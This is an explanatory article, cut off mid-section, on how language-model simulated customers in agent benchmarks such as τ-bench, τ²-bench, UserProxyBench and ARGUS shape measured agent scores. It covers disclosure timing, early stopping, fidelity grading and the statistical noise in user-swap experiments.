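# How simulated users affect the measured performance of AI agents

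## What a simulated user does in an agent test

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in conversation with another AI system so that developers can test that system. The method is common in tests of customer-service agents, and researchers also use it for medical diagnosis and software engineering. Much of its appeal is its low cost. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a widely used customer-service benchmark, each simulated retail customer cost about 23 US cents in model fees. To run the same benchmark with real people as customers, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had to recruit 451 participants for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

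The simulated user controls what information the agent gets, when it gets it, and when the conversation ends, all of which affect whether the agent succeeds. Changing the simulated user can therefore raise or lower an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

The *agent* is the AI system under test. The *simulator*, or simulated user, is everything that stands in for a person: a language model, its prompt, any tools it can operate, and its rule for ending the conversation. The language model inside it, for example GPT-4.1, is the *user model*. The *portrayed user* is the person the simulator is told to play, who has a goal, some knowledge and some level of skill. A *persona* is a written description of that person's character and skill. Experimenters can vary these separately. Yao and colleagues tried four simulators on the same airline tasks: one simply replied, one wrote out its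 reasoning first, and two had a model check each draft before sending it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the user model.

Simulated users are older than large language models. In 2000, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert published a statistical model of human-machine dialogue for systems that had to learn a conversational strategy, which *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites. Later researchers built simulators from hand-written rules, symbolic specifications or statistics, often to train systems that booked flights or restaurants. People had to write the rules or annotate the data for each new domain, whereas a language model can simulate a customer from a paragraph of plain English. The purpose also shifted from training systems to measuring them. The first version of *τ-bench*, released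 in June 2024, used simulated customers to measure how reliable an agent is, so flaws in those customers affect the published score.

### One conversation in τ-bench

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail tasks are set in an imaginary online shop with 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. In one of them, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who lives in postcode 80217. Her instructions are to return a water bottle, to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and to mention the two requests together. If the shop can do only one of them, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know the saving either way. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad today and "very brief".

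The simulator receives this text as its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts. The only other text it receives is its conversation with the agent. It has no access to the shop's database, the agent's tool calls or the correct answer. The agent has a written shop policy and tools, which are functions for looking up a customer, reading an order or starting a return. It never receives the simulator's instruction, so all its information about what Mei wants has to come from the simulator.

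Given the shop's policy, a successful conversation runs roughly like this:

1. The simulator opens with both requests, in few words.
2. The agent has to identify the customer before doing anything else, by e-mail address or by name and postcode. Mei's instruction contains no e-mail address, so the simulator should give her name and postcode.
3. The agent finds the order, reads the price of the bottle ($54.04) and searches the catalogue for the cheapest pet bed and chair.
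4. Policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to explain that Mei must choose, and state both savings: $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange.
5. The simulator picks the return, because it saves more. The agent lists the details and waits for an explicit yes.
6. The agent calls the return tool. The simulator has nothing left to ask for and sends a stop marker, the word STOP set between hash signs, which ends the conversation and starts the grading.

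A program does the grading, in two parts. The action check compares the shop's database with a stored copy of what it should look like, which in this case differs from the original by a single return, of that bottle, to one particular credit card. The output check searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each check yields 1 or 0, and the task reward is their product:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

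An agent that returns the right bottle but describes the other saving as "about $42" receives a reward of 0. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could still receive a reward of 1 if it broke the policy by starting the return before the user said yes.

The simulator can easily spoil this task. If it follows "very brief" too literally and asks only about the bottle, a competent agent will process the return, have no reason to work out the saving on the exchange, and score zero even though the database is correct. The instruction to mention both requests together is presumably there to prevent this.

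### One permitted outcome, many conversations

The action check works only if there is a single right answer. Yao and colleagues give the example of a payment method. If the instruction doesn't specify one, the simulator may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the final database will differ even though the agent made no mistake. So the instruction, the policy and the customer's account must together allow exactly one outcome.

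The researchers drafted an instruction for the simulated user, ran it with an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, read the transcript and revised the wording, repeating this until they could find no ambiguity. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times with that agent and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. They still traced 4 of 40 failed conversations with a GPT-4o agent to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction. They also acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one agent introduces an implicit bias. An instruction that covers the questions the GPT-4-turbo agent asks may not cover those another agent asks.

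Fixing the outcome leaves the conversation free to vary, and τ-bench uses that freedom to measure consistency. Its reliability score, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. With n runs of a task, of which c succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

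The estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a task has four runs and three succeed, pass^1 is 3/4, the ordinary success rate. Four runs make six pairs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 1/2. The only group of four includes the failed run, so pass^4 is 0. The similar-looking pass@k, used in tests of code generation, requires only one success among k runs, so pass@2 for this task is 1. The GPT-4o agent solved 61.2 percent of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent.

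Most of the variation between the eight runs behind that drop probably comes from the simulator rather than from erratic behavior by the agent. The task, the database and the policy are the same every time, and the database responds to a given tool call in the same way. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulator. The agent is therefore close to deterministic, but the simulated customer phrases things differently in each run. Pass^8 measures how well the agent copes with the variety this simulator happens to produce. If the simulator sent nearly identical messages each time, the same agent would tend to repeat its successes and failures, and its pass^8 would be much closer to its pass^1.

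### Customers who can act: τ²-bench

Mei Davis can only talk, which is enough in a shop, where the agent does all the work. But someone who calls about a broken phone has to press the buttons. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the two earlier domains and added a telephone company whose simulated customers have their own tools. Each customer has a mock phone, a small program with 15 functions that read its state and 15 that change it. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. The phone and the company's records are linked, so when the agent enables roaming on the account, the customer's phone can roam.

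In one published conversation, the portrayed user, John Smith, reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The set-up code has already switched on airplane mode and unseated the SIM card. The agent cannot see the phone, so it asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are any signal bars. The simulator calls a status function, which reports that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. The simulator answers only the agent's two questions and doesn't mention the SIM card. The agent has it switch airplane mode off, which doesn't help, then check the SIM card, take it out and put it back. The signal returns, and the simulator ends the conversation. A simulator that read out the whole status report would have saved the agent a round of diagnosis.

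The simulated user's reticence comes from its prompt. Barres and colleagues tell the simulator to disclose information progressively and wait for the agent to ask, to treat anything missing from its scenario as unknown, to call a tool only at the agent's request, and to refuse to perform several actions at once. They also give it three ways to end a conversation, for when the customer is satisfied, when the customer is transferred to another representative, and when the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. *τ^τ-Bench* (September 2026) prints almost the same core rules.

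Grading in the telephone domain uses assertions, short functions that test the final state. For John Smith, the program checks that the phone's service status is "connected". Because each fault has its own set-up, repair and check functions, Barres and colleagues could automatically combine 15 groups of faults into 2,285 tasks, of which they use 114. The simulator also has less to make up, since it can look up the phone's signal strength instead of inventing one. In the researchers' own audit, it made fewer errors on telephone tasks than on shop tasks.

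Giving the customer tools also allows a comparison that was not possible in τ-bench. In a "no-user" mode, the agent receives a written summary of the problem and operates the phone itself. Single-run success was lower in the normal mode than in this one, by 18 percentage points for an agent built on GPT-4.1 and by 25 points for one built on o4-mini. Barres and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of communicating and coordinating with a user. The loss would presumably have been smaller, though, with a simulated user who volunteered the state of the SIM card.

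The third change is to the customer's persona. Each telephone task has one of three persona settings, assigned at random, one of which adds no description. The "Easy" persona is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with ordinary phone functions. The "Hard" persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and worries that a reboot will erase photos of the grandchildren. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. The librarian's description also includes the line "You only share information when specifically asked", so the persona affects what information the user volunteers as well as the tone.

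For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues ran each task four times with both the agent and the simulator at temperature 0, whereas τ-bench set its simulator to 1. Both benchmarks use the same formula for pass^4, but the four conversations should vary less in τ²-bench. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the series, released a third version, *τ³-Bench*. It corrects tasks in the existing domains, adds a banking domain, and introduces a simulator that speaks aloud, with adjustable settings for the caller's patience and readiness to interrupt.

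### Following the script and resembling a person

A simulated user can be judged on *role adherence*, which is how well it follows the test's instructions, and on *human realism*, which is how closely it behaves like real people in the same situation. Grading in τ-bench depends on role adherence, since a simulated customer who departs from the script may ask for something that the stored answer doesn't allow. Any claim about how an agent will do with real customers depends on human realism.

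GPT-4o can play a τ-bench customer and pursue the scripted goal without writing much like a person. Zhou and colleagues found politeness markers in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent of the messages people wrote for the same tasks. Only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on the human side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, so that it learned to write as users do. It scored 94.55 for the variety of its opening messages, close to real users (94.01) and far above GPT-4o (74.42). But it did badly as a τ-bench customer. Zhou and colleagues found that it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

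Naous and colleagues showed that the model was realistic in open-ended chat, but not all of that realism carried over to τ-bench, where its messages contained nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers as people's did. In their own tests, it also kept to the user's role better than ordinary assistant models prompted to play a user. However, those tests measured whether it stuck to a simple question when the assistant tried to change the subject or turn the question back on it, and it was trained with one-line summaries of what a user wanted. Mei Davis's instruction is much more demanding, with conditions and fallback preferences, so the role-keeping result may not apply to it.

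In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b, and with three other models specialised in imitating people, than it did with real people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. That is a fault in the test, so the lower scores are little evidence that lifelike customers are harder to serve.

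### Six routes from the simulator to the score

A simulated user affects an agent's score most directly through the information it gives. In another τ-bench retail task, the simulator plays Mei Kovacs, and its instructions include a user name and a postcode. When the agent asked for an e-mail address, the simulator made one up. The lookup failed, and the agent had to start the identification again, which used extra steps out of the 30 actions allowed per task. The opposite fault, *premature disclosure*, helps the agent. The simulator goes against its instructions and gives a detail before the agent has asked for it, so the agent gets credit without having had to work out what to ask.

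The timing of a simulated user's statements can affect the result even when every fact is correct. One simulator played Yusuf Rossi, a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. It mentioned "a couple of exchanges" but then described only the keyboard. The agent exchanged the keyboard at once, which closed the order to further exchanges, so the thermostat request failed. Yao and colleagues count this as the agent's error, and under the shop's policy it is, because the agent should have checked that the list was complete. But the same agent might well have passed if the simulator had described both items in one message.

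The simulator's actions matter most in the telephone domain, where the grader inspects the phone that the simulator operates, so a wrong tap can directly cause the agent to fail. In the shop, the simulator can only consent to the agent's choices. Mei Kovacs also wanted a dimmer desk lamp, and her simulator approved the agent's wrong choice without checking it against the instruction. A simulator that checked could have caught the mistake and improved the agent's score.

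Simulated users also differ in persistence. When things go badly, they may repeat a request, argue with a refusal, lose patience or quietly accept. Simulators in the style of τ-bench mostly portray cooperative customers, and *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds four kinds of uncooperative behaviour to them to test how agents cope.

The simulator must also decide when to end the conversation, which is hard to get right. Stopping too early leaves the work half done in the database, while continuing too long gives the agent extra chances to repair an error or make a new one. Naous and colleagues cite earlier work in which assistant models playing users rarely ended conversations. A τ-bench customer cannot see the database, so it has to rely on the agent to say when the job is finished. If the agent wrongly says it is, the customer may send the stop marker, and the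 agent then scores zero.

The last way a simulator can affect an agent's score is through grading. In τ-bench, a program assigns the task reward, so the simulator can affect it only through the conversation. Other tests also use the simulator to rate the agent, such as on whether it met the user's request or how natural it seemed. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a separate role from producing the customer's messages. In these tests, a more lenient simulator can raise an agent's score even when the conversation is the same.

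## How the score moves when only the simulated user changes

To measure the combined effect of these routes, researchers run a *user swap*, in which the same agent repeats the same tasks with different simulators. Seshadri and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, three times with each of four user models. The agent solved 67.0 percent of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

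That doesn't necessarily mean Sonnet 4.5 is better at playing customers. The tasks had been public for more than a year when it came out, so it may have seen them in training, and Seshadri and colleagues say it is hard to separate the effect of this from that of its greater ability. A simulator that has partly memorized the right answer could presumably steer the agent towards it.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept a GPT-5.5 agent fixed and had seven user models play the customer in 375 tasks from four domains of the τ-bench series (telephone support, airline, retail and banking). The agent's mean reward across the four domains ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on the user model. Scores in airline and retail varied much more. In retail, the agent solved 58.8 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer and 88.6 percent with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Its airline score ranged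 from 64 to 92 percent, while its banking score stayed between 41.2 and 45.8 percent.

### How much of the range is chance

Each of the seven user models played the customer only once per task. Even identical simulators would have produced different scores, because a simulated customer's wording varies from run to run and some conversations fail by chance.

A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the agent had the same chance *p* of solving any airline task, whoever played the customer. Its score over *n* tasks would then have a standard error (the typical distance between the score and *p*) of

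$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.834 \times 0.166}{50}} \approx 0.053$$

Here 0.834 is the average of the seven airline scores. A single score is therefore uncertain by about 5 points. The range is more uncertain still, because it compares the highest of the seven scores with the lowest, and chance tends to push those two apart. The highest and lowest of seven draws from a normal distribution are 2.70 standard deviations apart on average. Seven identical simulators would therefore typically produce an airline range of about 14 points, half the 28 that Jain and Sandhu observed. One time in 20, the range would exceed 4.17 standard errors, or 22 points.

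The same calculation for the other domains gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Domain | Tasks | Observed range | Typical range by chance | Range that chance exceeds 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 114 | 13.2 | 7 | 11 |
| Airline | 50 | 28.0 | 14 | 22 |
| Retail | 114 | 29.8 | 11 | 16 |
| Banking | 97 | 4.6 | 14 | 21 |
| Average of the four | 375 | 15.2 | 6 | 9 |

Chance alone is thus unlikely to explain the movement in retail or in the overall average. The airline result is more fragile because it depends on one simulator, GPT-5.4-mini. Without it, the other six airline scores lie between 80 and 92 percent, and six identical simulators would typically show a 12-point range by chance. The retail range without GPT-5.4-mini is still almost 17 points, and chance would produce a range above 15 points only one time in 20.

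The formula somewhat overstates the role of chance, because it treats all tasks as equally hard. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, adds no random variation. This is probably why the banking scores lie so close together. Seshadri and colleagues measured a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points between runs, where the formula would predict 4.3. If the airline scores in UserProxyBench varied as little, identical simulators would typically produce a range of about 9 points rather than 14. When Seshadri and colleagues swapped simulators, their four average scores spanned 8.9 points, whereas chance alone would typically produce a range of about 3.

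No single correction will suit every agent, though. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that the standard deviation between repeated runs ranged from 0.5 to 9.9 points across eight agents. The only safe course is to repeat the runs. Running each airline task four times would halve the standard error and narrow the typical chance range from 14 points to 7. It would also show whether a simulator spoils a given task every time or only occasionally. More runs would measure the simulators' effect on these 50 airline tasks more precisely, but they wouldn't show that the effect holds for other tasks.

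*Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents the training of an open model of that name, compares four agents in three domains of τ²-bench, with four runs per task and Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 or Sonnet 5 as the simulated customer. In the largest shift, an agent built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air solved 57.0 percent of retail tasks with Sonnet 4 and 80.7 percent with Sonnet 5, a difference of 23.7 points, or about eight standard errors. All four agents scored highest with Sonnet 5 in all three domains. If the simulators were interchangeable, the chance that the same one would give the highest score in all twelve comparisons would be about 1 in 180,000.

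In the same experiment, the simulator's effect on scores varied by domain and by agent. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised every agent's retail score by 5 to 18 points and lowered every agent's telephone score by 4 to 9 points. In retail, INTELLECT-3, another open model, scored 11 points above GLM-4.5-Air with Sonnet 4 as the customer, but 5 points below it with Sonnet 5.

Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of simulator. *BizAgentBench* (2026) has 50 long business tasks, such as reconciling receipts and then getting an account application approved. It tested a Qwen3.8-27B agent with four user models, three runs each, and the success rate ranged only from 30.7 to 36.0 percent. By the formula above, four identical simulators could easily have produced that range, so there is no sign of a simulator effect, although the test could have missed an effect of a few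 points. The tasks may explain the lower sensitivity, because a reference solution takes about 112 tool calls by the agent and 29 by the customer, so the agent can fail in many ways that have nothing to do with the customer.

### Grading the simulators

Jain and Sandhu also graded the simulators themselves, to see what lay behind the changing rewards. Their User Fidelity Score (UFS) measures role adherence. It does not measure human realism. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 read the customer's private instructions, the general rules for simulators and a sample conversation, and wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion had to cite the exact passage it rested on. GPT-5.6-Sol checked the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which user model had taken part. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the simulator meets criterion *j* in conversation *i*, and 0 if it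 does not. The score over *N* conversations is then

$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} c_{ij}$$

Because the score is a product, a conversation counts as faithful only if the simulator meets every criterion. Tasks average 5.7 criteria, so a simulator that met each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 0.75.

| User model | Mean reward of the GPT-5.5 agent | User Fidelity Score |
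|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The agent's reward is a poor guide to how well the simulator did its job. It was 13 points higher with Qwen3.6-35B as the simulator than with GPT-5.4-mini, although Qwen3.6-35B followed its instructions almost as badly. The simulator committed at least one violation in 24.4 percent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. In the telephone domain, the agent earned a reward of 0.947 with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini, but the fidelity score was 0.474 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.737 for GPT-4.1-mini.

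These mismatches arise because some errors affect the outcome far more than others. Jain and Sandhu sort the errors into four families. In a *groundedness* failure, the simulator invents something. For example, Gemma-26B told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. *Missed information* means that the simulator fails to give a fact or take an action the agent has requested. *Goal deviation* covers stopping too early, accepting a result that the instructions rule out, and giving up on the goal. The fourth family is *premature disclosure*.

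To estimate how much each kind of simulator error lowers the agent's success rate, Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without that error within each combination of user model and domain. Goal deviation was uncommon, with 134 failures in 2,618 scored conversations, but the agent's success rate was 51.5 percentage points lower when it occurred. Premature disclosure was the most common failure, with 480 cases, and the success rate was only 4.3 points lower when it occurred. That drop was not consistent across combinations, and in the median combination the agent did 3.3 points better with premature disclosure than without it.

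Goal deviation lowers the score so much because it can stop the agent from finishing the task. In a retail conversation that Barres and colleagues published from τ²-bench, the agent asked the customer to confirm that the list of changes to an order was complete, since it could modify the order only once. The simulator confirmed, asked the agent to proceed, thanked it and included the stop marker in the same message, which ended the conversation before the agent could make the changes.

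However, the 51.5 points probably overstate the effect of the simulators' mistakes. A simulated customer can accept a forbidden outcome only if the agent offers one, so some of these conversations may already have been going wrong. Even if the mistakes account for all 51.5 points, 134 such failures would lower the average reward over all seven simulators by less than 3 points. They can explain much of the 15-point gap between the best and the worst simulator only if most of them came from a few user models. Otherwise, much of the gap must come from the other families, or from things the criteria don't cover, such as how clearly a simulator words a request.

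### Premature disclosure

In one telephone task, Qwen3.6-35B broke the rule to wait for the agent's questions. Its first message included the caller's details before the agent had asked who was calling: "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent went on to solve the task and received the full reward.

Premature disclosure makes little difference to the reward, presumably because a competent agent would have asked for the name and number anyway, but it does reduce the agent's work. Successful conversations with premature disclosure had on average 1.06 fewer tool calls by the agent and 0.26 fewer questions than those without it. Jain and Sandhu found this with all seven user models. Because the agent gets the same reward for a shorter and easier conversation, a test meant to measure how well it gathers information measures this less well than it appears to.

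A similar difference shows up in programming. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who has a list of requirements. GPT-5.5 in that role tended to reveal the requirements over more turns than Claude Opus 4.7, which revealed them in groups, and sessions with GPT-5.5 were often 1.5 to 2 times as long. The agents did better with GPT-5.5, but it also inspected their work four to five times as often and criticized it in more detail. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) points out that changing the simulator changes several properties of the interaction at once, so a user swap by itself can't show that the agents did better because of the pace of disclosure.

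BizAgentBench includes an experiment that isolates disclosure better. In one condition, the agent received everything the customer knew in the opening request and had no simulated user to question, although it still needed the customer's approval where the rules required it. The success rate of a DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agent rose from 43.3 to 70.0 percent. A simulator normally leaks much less information than this, but the result shows that disclosure can greatly affect the score. The effect depends on what the simulator gives away. Any agent will ask for a phone number, but it may never ask about a limit on fees or a minimum balance that the customer wants to keep. Jain and Sandhu's finding that premature disclosure is nearly harmless may also depend on the agent. They tested only GPT-5.5, and a weaker agent that often forgets to ask could gain more from the same leak.

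### What people found when they read the conversations

Before these automatic scores, Barres and colleagues checked the simulator in τ²-bench by hand. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. Two annotators reviewed each conversation, consulting the simulator's rules and instructions, and marked errors in the customer's turns. An error was *critical* if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

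| Domain | Conversations | All errors | Critical errors | Broke conversation rules | Invented or misstated a detail | Left out an instruction | Ended too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) | 19 | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Telephone | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

(The caption in the paper denies that there were any critical errors in the telephone domain, but the figures beneath it and the main text both put them at 6 percent.)

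Most simulator errors did no harm. In the airline and retail domains, the most common error was breaking turn-taking rules, such as by mixing a tool call with ordinary text, and the agent could usually continue. Critical errors occurred mainly when the simulator omitted instructions or ended the conversation early. In one airline task, the simulator was supposed to ask for a human representative if the outbound flight was unavailable. When the agent reported that it was unavailable, the simulator instead told the agent to look for other flights and ended the conversation.

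Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in the telephone domain to the customer's tools, which let the simulator read the phone's state instead of making it up. The tools return plain text, and the phone determines what happens when the customer presses a button. The types of error fit this account. The annotators found 15 invented or misstated details in the airline conversations and none in the telephone ones. In every telephone error, the simulator announced its transfer to a human representative before the agent had arranged it.

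Tools may not fully explain the lower error rate in telephone support. Telephone customers just want the phone to work, so the simulated user has less to leave out than when it plays an airline customer, who may have a budget, a seating preference and a plan for what to do if the price is too high. Barres and colleagues did not test the effect of tools directly by giving them to the shop and airline customers. The samples are also small. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in overall error rates between retail and telephone support, but it could easily explain the difference in critical errors, which was six against three in 50 conversations each.

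Jain and Sandhu's results also make the telephone domain look less safe. Four of their seven user models had a fidelity score below 0.6 there, and Qwen3.6-35B scored only 0.254. Their criteria count every premature disclosure as a fault, while none of the eight telephone errors in the manual audit was of this kind. The two studies used different user models, so some of the difference may be real, but a simulator's error rate can't be determined without first defining what counts as an error.

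### How reliable the fidelity scores are

Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria in UserProxyBench, so any misreading of an instruction could carry over from the criteria to the grading. The check by GPT-5.6-Sol reduces this risk for the criteria, but not for the grading. The human check was limited to one of the two authors, who read ten tasks from start to finish and reviewed another 50 criteria and judgments, without blinding or a second reader.

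Jain and Sandhu ran one test that needs no judge. For telephone tasks, the benchmark lists the changes that the customer must make to the phone, so a program can check whether the simulator made them. It found a missing change in 54 of 658 conversations. In 23 of those 54, the simulator had still passed all its criteria, so the User Fidelity Score misses a fair number of serious errors. Correcting for them would shift the telephone scores by 0.009 to 0.070 and leave the user models in the same order.

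The order is less robust to the choice of criteria. When Jain and Sandhu removed the criteria about disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. How well a simulator withheld information was almost unrelated to how well it met the other criteria, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two parts of the score. A single fidelity score can therefore hide the errors that most affect the reward among many that hardly affect it.

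The user models also ran under different settings. GPT-5.4-mini used a high level of reasoning, while Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking because the test software did not pass on the setting. The scores apply to these particular simulators and are not a reliable ranking of the models.

### Giving the simulator an agenda

A clearer prompt may fix some simulator errors. In 4 of 50 BizAgentBench tasks, the simulated customer approved several requests at once or kept using its tools when it should have reported back to the agent. After the prompt was revised to spell out the order of actions, this happened in none of the tasks, although a drop from four to zero is small enough to be chance.

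Omitted instructions are harder to prevent with a prompt, because the simulator has to keep track of a growing conversation while it writes. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two jobs. Before the conversation, a language model turns the customer's instructions into a profile and a list of tasks. For Yusuf Rossi, whose simulator once asked for two exchanges but described only the keyboard, the profile contains his name, his postcode and a rule to raise all requests in one message if possible. The keyboard and the thermostat form a single task because they belong to the same order. A separate entry states that he will accept a keyboard without a backlight only if the agent reports that no keyboard meets all his requirements.

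The tasks form a stack, with the most urgent on top. At each turn, the simulator first updates the stack through four operations:

- *push* puts a new need on top, for example when the agent asks a question that the customer must answer first;
- *pop* removes the top item once the agent has dealt with it;
- *modify* changes a task when one of the customer's conditions comes true, such as the missing backlight;
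- *wait* leaves everything as it is.

The model then writes the customer's message in a separate step, given the updated stack. A request stays on the stack until an explicit operation removes it, so the simulator can't lose it just because the conversation has moved on.

Zheng and colleagues compared ARGUS with the ordinary τ²-bench simulator, using six user models, one fixed agent (the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3) and five runs per task. They graded the simulators on twelve yes-or-no checks in four groups and combined the results into a score out of 100. When the same Qwen3 model also played the customer, ARGUS raised the retail score from 73.1 to 91.3. Averaged over the user models, the rate of constraint violations, which include disclosing information too early and accepting forbidden outcomes, fell from 44.8 to 21.7 percent. Incomplete goals fell from 18.5 to 10.6 percent,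 and conversations that ended too early fell from 8.4 to 6.4 percent.

The better simulator changed the agent's results in both directions. In retail, the agent did better with all six user models, by 1.5 to 21.2 points. In the airline domain, role adherence also improved with all six, but the agent's success rate fell with four of them, with changes ranging from −5.2 to +2.0 points. A plausible reason is that a simulator that stops leaving out requests makes tasks easier to complete, while one that stops leaking and giving in makes them harder. The net effect depends on which fault was more common. The individual airline differences are small enough to be noise, though.

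ARGUS also reduced the share of successful conversations that contained a violation by the simulated customer. The share was 33.6 percent with ARGUS, compared with between 48.1 and 60.6 percent with the ordinary simulator and four other designs. In a typical case, a simulated traveller was supposed to ask for expensive hotels first and use price only to choose among them. When the agent offered two hotels, the simulator immediately picked the cheaper one. The booking happened to be right, so the agent passed without having to handle the preference.

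Part of the improvement comes from the tidier instructions rather than the stack. When Zheng and colleagues gave the ordinary simulator the same structured task list and matching rules, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the user model, the retail score rose from 65.1 to 78.0, compared with 85.6 for ARGUS. With Gemma3-27B in the airline domain, the tidier instructions alone didn't improve the score, but ARGUS raised it from 72.2 to 80.9.

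The grading has weaknesses like those in UserProxyBench. The same large Qwen3 model was the agent, the judge and one of the simulated customers. On a sample of 90 conversations, its judgments agreed well overall with those of five of the paper's authors. They agreed less well on constraint violations, where ARGUS made its largest gain. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ranked the simulator designs the same way in 92 percent of pairwise comparisons.

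With ARGUS, the agent's success rate depended less on the choice of user model in the retail and airline domains, but more in the telephone domain. In retail, the rate ranged from 32.6 to 56.0 percent across the six user models with the ordinary simulator and from 51.6 to 64.4 percent with ARGUS, so the spread fell from 23 points to 13. In the airline domain, the spread fell from 12 points to 8. In the telephone domain, where the simulator has to operate a phone as well as manage its agenda, it grew from 16 points to 26. The large Qwen3 model benefited much more from the agenda there than the smallest one did, and Zheng and colleagues note that small models struggle to carry out several stack operations in a row without mistakes. ARGUS also raises the cost of a conversation with the large model from about 0.24 US cents to 1.2. A small model that Zheng and colleagues trained to work this way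 costs about 0.1 cents per conversation and scored 85.8 for its behavior in retail.

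## Cooperation, patience and walking away

Even a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly portrays only the customer its designers described, and most designers describe a cooperative one. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that a τ-bench customer can't decline its assigned goal and stays until it has reached it. None of the three endings in τ²-bench is meant for a customer who loses patience.

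The user model determines the rest of the customer's manner. Developers train language models to be helpful and responsive, and Chen suggests that the training data contain very few examples of people who are losing interest and deflect curtly, stall or go silent. As a result, the simulated customer is patient unless the designer specifies otherwise.

Some tools let testers set the personalities of simulated users explicitly. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives each user personality scores between 0 and 1, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the testers choose. For a disagreeable population, they might set the mean for agreeableness to 0.2. The procedure doesn't require that value to match the customers the agent will serve.

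### Harder customers, same tasks

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim and colleagues made the customer more difficult while trying to keep every task solvable. They began with the τ-bench simulator, used GPT-4.1-mini as the user model, and added modules for four kinds of behavior:

- *Unavailable requests.* The customer has three extra wishes that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. The correct final database stays the same, so the agent only has to decline.
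- *Digressions.* The customer brings up unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them.
- *Impatience.* The customer may become abusive, make threats or demand speed when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. Anger becomes more likely with each such event, and an angry customer stays cynical until the end.
- *Incomplete messages.* The customer writes very little ("Book train, 2") or sends a message too early ("I want to res").

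A tracker splits the customer's goal into pieces of information and records which ones the agent has received. If a message breaks off, the missing piece counts as unsent and the customer has to give it again. Another module stops the customer from leaving while the agent still has something to do. GPT-4o-mini reads each finished conversation, and the researchers rerun any where the customer left out something essential.

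They tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of conversations about restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. Each agent attempted every task four times. The success rates, in percent, were:

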